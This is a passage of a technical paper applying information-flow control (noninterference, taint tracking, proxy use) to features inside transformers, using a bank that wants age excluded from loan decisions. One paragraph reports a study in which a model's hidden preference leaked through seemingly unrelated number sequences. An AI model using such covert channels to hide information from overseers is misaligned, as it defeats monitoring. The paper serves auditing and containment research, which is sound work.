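# Containing Unwanted Features Inside Transformers: An Information Flow Control Approach

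## How transformers move information, and how programs are kept from leaking it

Information flow control is the branch of computer security that defines and enforces what may influence what inside a program. It is usually used to protect secrets. For example, a payroll program has to read salaries, but its owner wants to know that nothing the program sends over the network depends on them. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have defined this kind of independence exactly, under the name noninterference, and developed several ways to check or approximate it. One is taint tracking, which marks a secret value and passes the mark to the values the program computes from it.

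Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, raise a similar problem. Suppose a bank drafts its loan decisions with a language model and wants the applicant's age to have no influence on the text. The model may well represent age in its internal numbers even if the application only mentions a graduation in 1983. Someone could flag that internal feature as forbidden. But noninterference and taint tracking were designed for ordinary programs, and it is far from obvious that they can be used to define what it means for the flagged feature not to affect the output, and to verify that it doesn't. The guarantee can be exact for a marked stretch of input text, but it is hard even to state for features and concepts.

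### The forward pass

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Most current models compute these probabilities with a decoder-only transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) gives this architecture's equations in a single notation.

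A forward pass, which is one run of the network, starts by looking up each token's embedding. This is a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is several thousand in a large model. The model then keeps one such vector per token position, called the residual stream, and updates it at every layer. Each layer adds to it twice, first the output of an attention block and then the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

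Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. An attention block consists of several heads that work side by side. To update position *i*, a head takes the residual stream at *i*, makes a query vector from it, and compares that query with a key vector from every position *j* up to and including *i*. The comparison gives one score per position, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then outputs

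Σ (over *j* ≤ *i*) *a*ᵢⱼ · *x*ⱼ · *W*

where *x*ⱼ is the residual stream at position *j*, *a*ᵢⱼ is the weight, and *W* is a learned matrix that fixes which part of *x*ⱼ the head copies and in what form. The sum stops at *i*, so a token can never affect the positions before it. A token can affect the positions after it through the content the head copies, and also through the weights alone. Because the weights sum to one, a token with a high score takes weight away from all the others, even when its own content adds next to nothing.

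The MLP works within a single position. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the model's neurons. Modern models also normalize the vector at each position before each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm, the variant in Llama 2, skips the subtraction. The divisor depends on every entry, so a change in one entry rescales all the others.

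After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax converts those scores into a probability distribution over the next token. The software around the network samples a token from this distribution, appends it to the input, and runs the network again. Any influence on the choice of one token therefore carries into every later step as ordinary input text.

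Because the design is additive, information can take many routes through a transformer, which matters for containment. Ferrando and colleagues expand a toy transformer with two layers, each with a single head that only multiplies by its matrix, and get four routes from input to output: one that bypasses both heads, one through each head alone, and one through both in turn. Each further layer doubles the number, so the same toy with 32 layers has more than four billion routes.

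A feature is a property of the input or the task that the model represents internally, such as the text being in French or the applicant being old. Many researchers work on the hypothesis that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the activation vector's extent along that direction gives the feature's strength. There is little reason to expect this direction to line up with a single coordinate of the residual stream. In a purely linear network, as Ferrando and colleagues note, one can rotate an internal vector and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output. Researchers commonly look for features with linear probes and sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from one site (a single layer, position and component) to predict a property already known for each input. A successful probe shows that the information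 is present at that site, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labeled inputs. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. The dictionary has more than *d* directions because models seem to store more features than they have dimensions. People then name a direction based on the texts on which it is active, and the name can be wrong.

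### Noninterference

Computer systems have long used access control to determine who may open a file. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that once a program has legitimately read the file, access control does not restrict where the contents go next. An information flow policy covers the whole path from input to output.

The standard form of such a policy comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They modelled a system as a machine with a state, a set of users who issue commands, and an output that each user can see. One group of users, G, does not interfere with another group, H, if deleting all of G's commands from the record would leave H's view unchanged. In symbols, for every sequence of commands *w* and every user *u* in H,

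output to *u* after *w* = output to *u* after (*w* without G's commands).

They give the example of a file that does not exist at the start. If the commands that create, write, modify or delete this file must not interfere with a certain user, the system must keep reporting to that user that the file does not exist, whatever anyone else does to it.

Noninterference takes a slightly different form for a program that takes inputs and returns outputs. Researchers divide the variables into high ones, which hold secrets, and low ones, which an observer can see. The program satisfies noninterference if any two runs that start with the same low values also end with the same low values, whatever their high values. Chong, in lecture slides on the semantics of information flow, traces this version to a notion that Cohen introduced in 1976 as strong dependency. The definition refers only to inputs and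 outputs, so a program may compute with secrets provided that its low outputs do not depend on them.

### Labels, taint and the branch that never ran

Most programs have too many possible inputs to compare every pair, so practical methods attach labels to values and track them through the computation. Denning set out the mathematics of these labels in 1976 in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Each object in a system has a security class, and a relation defines which classes may flow into which. A value that depends on two others receives the least class at or above both of theirs. The simplest case has two classes, low and high, and forbids only flow from high to low. Classes can also be sets of properties. A system that holds medical, financial and criminal records has eight classes, one for each subset of those three properties, and a number that depends on someone's medical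 and financial records may flow only into an object whose class includes both properties.

Classes with this structure form a lattice, and Denning derived the structure from what information flow means. For example, if the rules allow a program to copy *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, they must also allow it to copy *a* to *c* directly, since the program can already do so in two steps.

Taint tracking is a common form of information flow control with two classes, tainted and untainted. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, describe it as keeping one extra bit with each value while the program runs. The bit is on for data from a chosen source, and for the result of an operation if it is on for either operand. In their example, a program reads the number 20 from a user, doubles it, adds 5, and then tries to jump to address 45. The address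 is tainted because it was computed from the user's input, so the machine halts before the jump. The method can mark values that don't depend on the source (overtainting) or miss values that do (undertainting).

Undertainting has a systematic cause, which a three-line program makes plain. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, use it with a secret bit *x* and, in the reading that matters here, a public variable *y*:

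```
y := 1
if x = 0 then
    y := 0
```

Both assignments set *y* to a constant, and no line copies *x*, yet *y* ends up equal to *x*. Denning calls this an implicit flow, in which the secret travels through the decision about which line to run. In an explicit flow, the program transfers the value itself or something it calculated from the value, as in *y* := *x* + 1. Ordinary taint trackers follow explicit flows and ignore implicit ones. In *Explicit Secrecy*, Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues regard this as a deliberate trade of soundness for much greater practicality, because following every decision in a real programming language is hard.

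Tainting anything that the program assigns inside a branch on a secret condition catches only the run in which *x* is 0. When *x* is 1, the program skips the third line, so *y* keeps its clean label and its value of 1, and an observer who knows the program can conclude that *x* is 1. Fenton found a solution for variables whose class never changes, in a design that Denning describes. The machine silently skips any assignment to a low variable inside a high branch, so *y* in the example stays at 1 in both runs and reveals nothing. Another solution is to treat everything after the branch as secret. This is safe, but it soon makes the labels useless, a problem that Sabelfeld and Myers call label creep.

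Denning and Denning took a third approach, checking the program text before it runs, when both branches can be examined. Such a check has to be conservative, because an exact one would have to decide whether an arbitrary computation halts, which no procedure can do in general. Their certifier therefore rejects some harmless programs, such as one that copies a secret only if *x* is both zero and nonzero.

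The location where a program stores a value can also carry information. In an example from *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, a program starts with an array of zeros, writes a 1 at the position whose index is the secret, then scans the array and reports where it found the 1. The report reveals the whole secret, even though the value written was a constant.

### Why one run cannot settle the matter

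Many security rules concern single runs. If a rule forbids a program to write to the network after reading a file, a complete log of one run is enough to tell whether that run broke the rule. Noninterference can't be checked this way, because it depends on how a program's runs compare when the inputs differ. A log with *x* = 1 at the start and *y* = 1 at the end fits the leaking program above, and also a program whose only line is *y* := 1. The two programs behave differently when *x* is 0, which this log doesn't cover.

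Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, built a general theory around this observation. They model a system as the set of all its possible runs. An ordinary property classifies individual runs as good or bad, while a hyperproperty, such as noninterference, classifies whole sets of runs. A violation of noninterference in its simple form is always a pair of runs that agree on the public input and differ in the observable output, which is why Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety*, class it as a 2-safety property. One such pair refutes noninterference, but establishing it requires covering all pairs, by exhaustive search or by proof. A standard proof technique is self-composition, which joins two copies of the system into one larger system and then checks an ordinary single-run property of the combination. Beutner and Finkbeiner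 (2022) also start from this technique in *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification*.

A program that makes random choices can fail the simple form of noninterference even if its output carries no information about the secret, because two runs with identical inputs can produce different outputs. Generalized noninterference is a weaker condition. It requires that for any two runs, there is a third that has the second run's secret input and shows the observer what the first run showed. Anything the observer sees is then compatible with every possible secret. But this condition doesn't account for how likely each output is, so an observer who can repeat the computation many times may learn the secret from the output frequencies. Sabelfeld and Myers list such leaks as probabilistic channels.

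### Deliberate exceptions, and integrity

Strict noninterference rules out many useful programs. A login screen that rejects a wrong password reveals something about the right one, and publishing an average salary reveals something about the individual salaries. Deliberate, stated exceptions like these are called declassification. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort them by what the program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. A policy that covers only one of these can still allow leaks through another. If a policy lets a shop log four digits of a credit card number but doesn't restrict who picks them, an attacker can ask for different digits at each purchase and collect the entire number.

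The two-run definition can allow exceptions for what a program releases. To let a program reveal whether a secret number is odd or even, and nothing else, we require equal outputs only when the two secrets are both odd or both even. Similarly, if the law lets the bank treat minors differently, the bank could require equal outputs for any two ages on the same side of eighteen.

The bank wants to keep age from influencing the decision, even though whoever reads the decision may know the applicant's age. Security researchers treat this as a matter of integrity, which keeps information from arriving from the wrong sources, rather than confidentiality, which keeps it from reaching the wrong destinations. Biba first observed that the two are mirror images, so the same definitions and label rules serve both. The integrity counterpart of declassification is called endorsement. Sabelfeld and Myers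 note that the symmetry is limited, because a system can also damage integrity by computing the wrong answer. So a proof that age has no influence on a loan decision would not show that the decision is a good one.

### The same roles in a transformer

When these ideas are applied to a language model, the program is the forward pass with its trained weights, and the secret is the flagged feature, whether the concern is secrecy or integrity. The rest of the input counts as public. The observer sees the full next-token probability distribution before any sampling.

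The next-token distribution is a better choice of observation than a single sampled token. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so any reply is possible after any prompt. If the observation were a sampled token, a model whose wording depended heavily on age would therefore still satisfy generalized noninterference. With fixed weights, the distribution is a deterministic function of the input, apart from small numerical differences between machines, so the simple two-run definition applies to it. Comparing distributions also covers longer outputs. If two inputs give the same next-token distribution after every possible continuation, they give the same distribution over entire replies, because the probability of a reply is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens.

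Implicit flows have no direct counterpart in a standard transformer, which carries out the same operations whatever the input and so has no branch that goes unexecuted. The nearest equivalent is the attention weight, through which a token can change what a head copies from other tokens while contributing almost nothing itself. An equivalent for the secret is harder to find. A program variable has a name and a storage location, so a tester can change its value without changing any other variable. A feature has neither, and "the same input with a different age" could mean replacing the words that state the age, changing a number inside the network, or rewriting the application as an older person would have written it.

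## What it means for a flagged feature not to influence the output

Each of the three readings of "the same input with a different age" gives a different definition of noninterference. In all three definitions, M(*x*) is the model's next-token distribution on input *x*.

The span-level definition concerns the text. Someone marks a set *S* of token positions, such as the line of the loan application that states the applicant's age. M(*x*; *S* ← *s*) is the output when those positions hold the tokens *s* and the rest of *x* stays the same. Span-level noninterference holds if, for every input *x* and all fillings *s* and *s*′,

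M(*x*; *S* ← *s*) = M(*x*; *S* ← *s*′).

The fillings must be the same length, because a longer one would push the later tokens to new positions, and that shift alone could change the model's output. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) states the same condition for networks that take a fixed list of numbers, some public and some secret.

The coordinate-level definition concerns a number *f* at one site in the network. A tester runs the model on *x* up to that site, overwrites *f* with a value *v*, and lets the forward pass continue, which gives the output M(*x*; *f* ← *v*). Coordinate-level noninterference holds if, for every input *x* and all values *v* and *v*′,

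M(*x*; *f* ← *v*) = M(*x*; *f* ← *v*′).

One of the two values may be the one *f* would have had anyway, so the condition also implies that overwriting *f* never changes the model's ordinary output.

If the feature is a direction *u* of length one, the tester replaces the activation vector *h* with *h* + (*v* − *u*·*h*)*u*. This sets the component along *u* to *v* and changes nothing at right angles to *u*. But the directions of other features may not be at right angles to *u*. If another feature's direction has a dot product of 0.3 with *u*, raising *f* by 2 also raises the reading of the other feature by 0.6, and either feature could have caused a change in the output. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) addresses this by fine-tuning a language model around a fixed sparse autoencoder in a middle layer, with a penalty that pushes the feature directions towards right angles. This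 reduced the overlap without lowering performance on the target dataset.

The concept-level definition concerns the applicant's age itself, wherever the text expresses it and wherever the model encodes it. It requires

M(*x*) = M(*x*′)

for every pair of inputs *x* and *x*′ that differ only in the flagged concept. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) puts this in causal terms. If *X*(*z*) is the input as it would have been had the concept taken the value *z*, a predictor is counterfactually invariant when its outputs on *X*(*z*) and *X*(*z*′) are equal "almost everywhere" for all *z* and *z*′. The qualification allows exceptions that have probability zero.

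### A network with two numbers

A very small network is enough to show how the definitions differ. Its state is a pair (*f*, *g*), where *f* is the flagged feature and *g* is, for now, the applicant's income. A single layer adds 0.5*f* to *g*, and the network then outputs the sum of the two numbers, 1.5*f* + *g*.

Suppose the bank tries to contain *f* by setting it to zero. If it does this before the layer, the layer adds nothing to *g*, so the output is *g*. If it does this after the layer, the state is (0, *g* + 0.5*f*) and the output is *g* + 0.5*f*. Changing the original value of *f* from 0 to 2 then still shifts the output by 1, because the layer has already added half of *f* to *g*.

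Whether the late version satisfies coordinate-level noninterference depends on where the tester overwrites *f*. Overwriting it at the start changes the output, but overwriting it between the layer and the reset does not, because the reset erases the new value. Any reset passes a test that overwrites the feature just before it, so a useful test has to begin upstream, where the feature first appears.

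Now suppose a concept *c*, the applicant's age, determines both numbers, so that *f* = *c* and *g* = *c*. With the early reset, overwriting *f* at the start still does not change the output for any applicant, so coordinate-level noninterference holds. But the output is still the applicant's age, because the output is *g* and *g* = *c*.

| Containment | Output | Shift when only *f* goes from 0 to 2 | Output if *f* = *g* = *c* | Shift when *c* goes from 0 to 2 |
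|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5*f* + *g* | 3 | 2.5*c* | 5 |
| *f* set to zero before the layer | *g* | 0 | *c* | 2 |
| *f* set to zero after the layer | *g* + 0.5*f* | 1 | 1.5*c* | 3 |

Span-level noninterference can fail to cover the concept in the same way. Suppose the application has two tokens, a stated age that determines *f* and a graduation year that determines *g*. With the early reset, replacing the first token never changes the output. But older applicants tend to have earlier graduation years, so information about age still reaches the output through the second token. A span-level guarantee covers a concept only if everything in the text that depends on the concept lies inside the marked span.

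Concept-level noninterference can also hold when coordinate-level noninterference fails. Suppose *c* determines both numbers, with *f* = *c* and *g* = −1.5*c*. Without containment, their contributions cancel and the output is always 0, so concept-level noninterference holds. Coordinate-level noninterference fails because overwriting *f* alone changes the output. If the bank sets *f* to zero before the layer, the output becomes −1.5*c*, so containment makes the output depend on age when it didn't in the original network.

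### Finding inputs that differ only in the concept

A tester can replace tokens or overwrite a coordinate exactly. Changing only the concept is harder, because the tester has to write a second text, and the new words introduce other differences. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, describe every such edit as a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for an intervention that changes several things at once. They gave 919 medical questions about patients to the language model DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing a single sentence without changing its meaning changed the answer in 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

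Yang and colleagues therefore propose comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens. When they applied this to an earlier study of how patient gender and writing style affect medical language models, only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect larger than the baseline. The method can detect real effects, since it revealed a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies. But it tests only whether the model reacts more to gender than to wording in general, which is a narrower question than noninterference. A model that reacts equally to both would show no effect above the baseline, even though its answers would still depend on gender.

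Another way to get clean pairs is to generate the texts from a known process, as Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) do in *LIBERTy*. For a dataset of CVs, they specify a causal graph of concepts such as race and experience, choose a value for each, and have a language model write a CV with those values. To make the matching CV, they change the value of one concept, recompute the concepts that depend on it, keep all the random choices fixed, and have the model write again.

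This defines "differ only in the concept" exactly, but the definition depends on the graph. If the graph has an arrow from age to work experience, the older version of an applicant will also have more experience, and a lending model that rewards experience will violate concept-level noninterference. A bank that considers experience a legitimate basis for lending would have to hold it fixed in the pairs. So determining which pairs to compare requires flagging a concept and also deciding which of its consequences count.

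### Tolerances and averages

Wurm calls exact noninterference "the wrong specification for a trained model". A network will fail it if the secret correlated with anything at all in the training data, usually by a margin too small to matter. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, also consider it too strong a target for systems built on language models, since any token may weakly affect any later one. The usual relaxation is to choose a distance *d* between output distributions and a tolerance ε:

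- span-level: *d*(M(*x*; *S* ← *s*), M(*x*; *S* ← *s*′)) ≤ ε for all *x*, *s* and *s*′
- coordinate-level: *d*(M(*x*; *f* ← *v*), M(*x*; *f* ← *v*′)) ≤ ε for all *x*, *v* and *v*′
- concept-level: *d*(M(*x*), M(*x*′)) ≤ ε for all *x* and *x*′ that differ only in the concept

Each of these versions must still hold for all inputs. In the small network, the distance is the difference between two numbers. If *f* always lies between 0 and 2, the late reset satisfies the coordinate-level version at the start with ε = 1. If *f* has no upper limit, no ε is large enough.

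Security researchers have long used such relaxations. *Data-Driven Debugging for Functional Side Channels* (2018) applies one to running times, where measurement noise makes exact equality pointless. *Approximate Non-Interference*, by Di Pierro, Hankin and Wiklicky, relates the tolerance to the number of statistical tests an observer would need to tell two behaviours apart. In one of its examples, a public bit is 0 with probability 3/4 if a secret number is even and 1/4 if it is odd. An observer can detect this difference of 1/2 after a handful of runs. For probabilities near one half, the number of runs needed grows roughly as 1/ε², so detecting a difference of 0.01 takes something like ten thousand.

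The choice of distance matters when the harmful output is rare. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the difference is less than 0.01, but the token has become a hundred times as likely. Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about personal data, limits the ratio instead. Changing one person's entry in a database can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, note that this is the same as noninterference when ε = 0. For a language model, such a limit on each token weakens as the reply gets longer, because the factors multiply. With ε = 0.01, one token's probability can change by up to about 1%, but the probability of a particular 500-token reply can change by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148.

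The same paper gives an example much like the network in which *c* determines both numbers. Ada and her son Byron both take part in a survey about a genetic disease, and differential privacy limits how much each answer can affect the published result. But Ada's condition also affects whether Byron has the disease, so it influences the result through both answers and can change it by up to twice the limit for one. Similarly, a bound on the effect of one coordinate does not bound the effect of a concept that uses several.

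Experiments mostly report averages. One common measure is the flip rate, the share of tested pairs on which the model's answer changes. Yang and colleagues note that it misses a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, since the answer stays the same. They prefer to calculate a distance between the two distributions for each pair and average those distances. Toker and colleagues distinguish a concept's effect on one text from its average effect over many. The average effect can be zero even when individual effects are large, if increases and decreases cancel out. Distances can't cancel out, but averaging them can hide rare failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average of 0.001 is compatible with a complete change of output on one pair in every thousand. Štorek and colleagues propose a measure that concerns small changes to a span within a single prompt, so it neither covers all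 inputs nor averages over them.

Some relaxations do not compare pairs. Wurm's output indistinguishability compares two groups of inputs, and holds if every output from one group lies within a tolerance of some output from the other, and vice versa. Suppose an application contains an irrelevant bit *r*, and the model approves young applicants when *r* = 1 and old applicants when *r* = 0. Both groups then receive both decisions, so the two sets of outputs are identical, even though changing any applicant's age alone would reverse the decision. The condition is therefore suitable for secrecy but not for the bank, which needs integrity.

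If *r* is a fair coin flip, approval rates are also the same for old and young, so a purely statistical audit finds nothing. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes, 2023) shows more generally that counterfactual invariance implies certain conditional independences between the concept and the output, but that those independences cannot be used to measure how close a model comes to counterfactual invariance.

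### Interference as a causal effect

The coin-flip example shows that noninterference is about causation, not correlation. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, made this a theorem using Judea Pearl's theory of causation. In that theory, each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables, and an intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant. One variable has an effect on another if setting the first to two different values gives the second two different probability distributions. The theorem is that a system has noninterference exactly when, under every fixed setting of the low inputs, the high inputs have no effect on the low outputs.

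The three definitions differ in where the intervention takes place. Researchers intervene on a span in the input and on a coordinate partway through the computation, using techniques such as activation patching for the latter. In both cases the equations come from the network. An intervention on a concept such as age takes place before the applicant writes the text, so the equations must also describe how applicants of different ages write applications, and the network's weights don't contain that information.

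Tschantz and colleagues were mainly interested in systems that an analyst can study only from outside. Their chief example was Google's use of information about website visitors to select advertisements. The analyst can send some inputs and observe some outputs, but can't read the program or return it to an earlier state. They proved that, under these conditions, any analysis that ever reports interference is unsound, meaning that it would give the same report about some system that has none. For any record of inputs and outputs that leads to such a report, a second system could produce the same outputs whatever anyone sends it. That system has no interference but would leave an identical record, so the analysis would wrongly report interference there too. A similar argument applies to any analysis that ever reports noninterference, as long as there are at least two possible secrets and two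 possible outputs.

Someone with a language model's weights can run the model twice from the same starting state, so a single pair of runs with different outputs proves interference. Proving noninterference still requires covering all pairs, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a ten-token span can be filled in about 10⁴⁷ ways for each surrounding text.

A customer who uses a model through a company's online service is closer to the advertising case, because the company may change the model between requests and the service may return only sampled text. For such cases, Tschantz and colleagues recommend a randomized experiment. The analyst randomly assigns each of many separate sessions one of two values of the secret, treats the sessions otherwise identically, and checks whether the outputs differ by more than chance would explain. This can give strong evidence of interference, but they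 leave detecting noninterference to future work.

An effect found in this way is also a property of the whole system behind the interface. For example, Google might pass a visitor's details to an advertiser, whose response then changes the advertisement. The combined system then has interference even if Google's own part has none. The same problem arises when a language model service has a separate content filter or search tool.

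### Proxy use

A lender that never looks at race can still discriminate through zip codes. To cover such cases, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, define proxy use by looking at the steps inside a program. They split the program into an intermediate computation and the remainder, which takes the intermediate result as one of its inputs. The program has proxy use of a protected attribute if some split meets two conditions:

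- Association: across the population, the intermediate result determines the attribute, and the attribute determines the intermediate result.
- Influence: for some values of the other inputs, changing the intermediate result alone changes the output.

"Containing Unwanted Features Inside Transformers: An Information Flow Control Approach" describes influence in this sense as identical to interference, which is essentially a failure of coordinate-level noninterference at a site that also carries information about the attribute.

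*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a bank that serves two mostly white zip codes and two mostly black ones. Lending only in the white zip codes is proxy use of race, but lending in one white and one black zip code is not, even though the bank could infer each applicant's likely race from the same data. The bank could disguise the first policy by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably decline. An auditor who sees only the offers may then miss the pattern, but the program still checks for white zip codes, and that check influences its output.

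In the small network with *f* = *g* = *c* and the early reset, *f* meets the association condition but not the influence condition, because the reset discards it. The other number, *g*, meets both, so the network has proxy use of *c* that the coordinate-level test of *f* did not detect. If *g* is instead an income unrelated to age, the early reset leaves no proxy use, but the late reset leaves some in the 0.5*f* that the layer adds to *g*. An analyst has to examine this term separately to find the proxy use, because the sum *g* + 0.5*f* is not equivalent to age.

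The canceling network, with *f* = *c* and *g* = −1.5*c*, has proxy use as well, since *f* is equivalent to *c* and changing it alone changes the output. Here the definition forbids something that concept-level noninterference permits. Datta and colleagues prove that a definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs would run into a contradiction in such cases. They list four properties that seem reasonable:

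- A model that is influenced by the protected attribute as a direct input uses it.
- Computing that input from the other inputs, where they determine it, doesn't remove the use.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- If the inputs are independent of the attribute, there is no use.

The canceling network shows how these properties conflict. *f* influences its output, 1.5*f* + *g*, and *f* equals *c*, so by the first property the network uses *c*. In this population *f* always equals −*g*/1.5, and by the second property the network still uses *c* after that substitution. The output is then −*g* + *g*, which is 0 for every *g*. By the last two properties, a network that always outputs 0 uses nothing, including *c*. Proxy use avoids this contradiction because it is defined by the program's steps, so one program can have proxy use while another that computes the same function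 does not.

Perfect association is rare in real data, so Datta and colleagues also give a version with thresholds. They score the association between an intermediate result *X* and an attribute *Z* as

1 − (H(*X* | *Z*) + H(*Z* | *X*)) / H(*X*, *Z*),

where H(*X* | *Z*) is the uncertainty about *X*, in bits, that remains for someone who knows *Z*, and H(*X*, *Z*) is the uncertainty about both together. The score is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for independent quantities. They measure influence as the probability that the output changes when the program uses the intermediate result from another randomly chosen person. This is an average over the population, so a feature that reverses the decision for one applicant in a million can fall below the threshold, whereas noninterference forbids even that one case.

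The two-way association condition permits some violations of concept-level noninterference. Suppose *f* stays at zero throughout, and the network reads *g* directly from the application, where *g* = *c* + *r*. Independent fair coin flips set *c* to 0 or 2 and *r* to 0 or 1. Changing *c* shifts the output by 2, so it violates noninterference. But although *g* determines *c*, knowing *c* leaves one of *g*'s two bits unknown, so the score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, this is not proxy use. Datta and colleagues chose the two-way condition because a large set of inputs, taken together, can usually predict a protected attribute, and banning anything that predicts it would rule out most machine-learned models.

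They also let a human reviewer examine each proxy use and decide whether to approve it. For example, the reviewer may approve the use of an applicant's income because it is directly relevant to repaying a loan, even if income is a strong proxy for a protected attribute. Strict noninterference does not allow such approvals, which would count as declassification or endorsement.

Datta and colleagues' implementation examines individual expressions in a program, so it can miss a large number of separate proxies that each have little influence but are powerful together. They acknowledge this gap, which is the most important one for transformers. They tested the implementation on decision trees, random forests and linear models, and left deep learning to future work because a deep network written in their programming language would be prohibitively large.

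## Tracking taint labels through the layers

Taint tracking could avoid comparing pairs of runs by labeling the flagged value and checking whether the label reaches the output. A transformer performs the same operations on every input, so a tracker based only on which values feed into which others assigns the same labels every time, and one pass covers all inputs. If the tracker is sound, meaning that it labels every value the flagged one can affect, an unlabeled output proves noninterference.

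### A rule for each operation

The smallest unit a tracker can label is a single number, such as one coordinate of the residual stream. When the network adds two numbers, the sum needs a label if either of them has one. Every block adds its output to the existing residual stream, so a labeled coordinate stays labeled through all later layers.

Matrix multiplication computes each output as a weighted sum of the inputs, *y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ. The output *y*ᵢ needs a label if any labeled *x*ⱼ has a nonzero weight *W*ᵢⱼ. Trained weights are almost never exactly zero, except in models trained to have sparse weights, so one labeled input is usually enough to label every output.

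Normalization also spreads a label from one entry to the whole vector. RMSNorm, for example, divides every entry by a number computed from all of them, so changing one entry can change the normalized values of the others. It turns (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13) and (3, 0) into about (1.41, 0), which changes the first value even though the first entry is 3 in both vectors.

The two matrix multiplications in an MLP also spread a label to all its outputs. In a particular run, the labeled input may have no effect. For example, a neuron with the ReLU function outputs zero for every negative input, so a small change to a negative input may not change the output. The output must still keep the label, because a larger change could make the input positive. The same problem arises with the assignment in the branch that never ran.

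In attention, the output at a position needs a label if any position up to and including it has one. Tracking only the content that a head copies would miss implicit flows, in which a flagged position changes the output through the attention weights. Suppose a head attends to an ordinary position with the value 1 and a flagged position with the value 0. If both have the same score, each gets a weight of 1/2 and the head outputs 0.5. If the flagged position's score rises by ln 3, its weight rises to 3/4, the ordinary position's weight falls to 1/4, and the output falls to 0.25. The flagged position adds zero to the sum in both cases, but raising its score halves the output.

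The final softmax divides every token's exponentiated score by the same total, so a label on any one score spreads to the entire next-token distribution and to the token sampled from it. With more than two classes, the tracker combines labels as in Denning's lattice.

### How far one label spreads

For a prompt of 100 tokens and a model with 32 layers, the forward pass has 3,200 states, counting the residual stream at each position after each layer. If an analyst flags one coordinate at position 10 after layer 8, normalization in layer 9 spreads the label to the whole vector, and attention passes it to every position from 10 to 100. From the end of that layer onward, every coordinate at all 91 positions has the label, so 91 × 24 = 2,184 states are labeled, or 68% of the total. A label that starts on the input token at position 10 reaches 91 × 32 = 2,912 states, or 91%.

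The last position is among them, so the output is labeled too. The only unlabeled states are at earlier positions or in earlier layers, which the flagged value could not have influenced. The labels therefore reflect only the order of the model's operations, which is an extreme case of label creep. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) make the same point about whole documents in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, where they note that every input taints the output because of attention and token-by-token generation.

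The label also spreads through generation. Suppose the bank's model reads an application with a flagged age and writes "declined". The word doesn't mention age, but the model chose it from a labeled distribution, so the tracker has to label it. The software then appends the word to the input, where its label spreads to all 32 states at its position and at every later position. The reply still needs its label even if the software later deletes the application.

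*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) builds this rule into LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, which are programs that call a language model and act on its replies. LLMbda treats the model as a black box. Each conversation has a label that combines the labels of all the messages sent so far, and every reply inherits that label. A program can avoid this buildup by clearing the conversation, or by asking its question in a temporary copy and then discarding the copy, but the answer keeps its label. Garby and colleagues prove that, under these rules, every program in the language satisfies a probabilistic form of noninterference, including programs that run code written by the model.

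Sampled tokens can carry information about a secret even when the text looks unrelated to it, which is a reason to label them. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) gave a language model a hidden instruction to love a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They searched for the instruction that best explained about 10,000 of these continuations. In 18 of 20 runs, the search found an instruction that named the right animal, though a single continuation would reveal much less.

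### Whether the labels are too coarse

A sound rule can label values that the flagged value does not affect, for example when the model discards information between them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost never end in the same internal state, even though softmax, normalization and the MLP's nonlinear function can each turn different inputs into the same output.

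Let *r*(*s*; *θ*) be the model's final internal vector at the last position for the prompt *s*, where *θ* stands for all the weights. The theorem is that, with probability one over the random initial weights,

*s* ≠ *s*′ implies *r*(*s*; *θ*) ≠ *r*(*s*′; *θ*)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. A function with this property is called injective. The theorem has three main assumptions:

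- Every component is analytic, which means that a power series describes it exactly around each point. Softmax and the GELU function used in many MLPs qualify, as does normalization with a small positive constant in the divisor. ReLU does not, because it has a corner at zero.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
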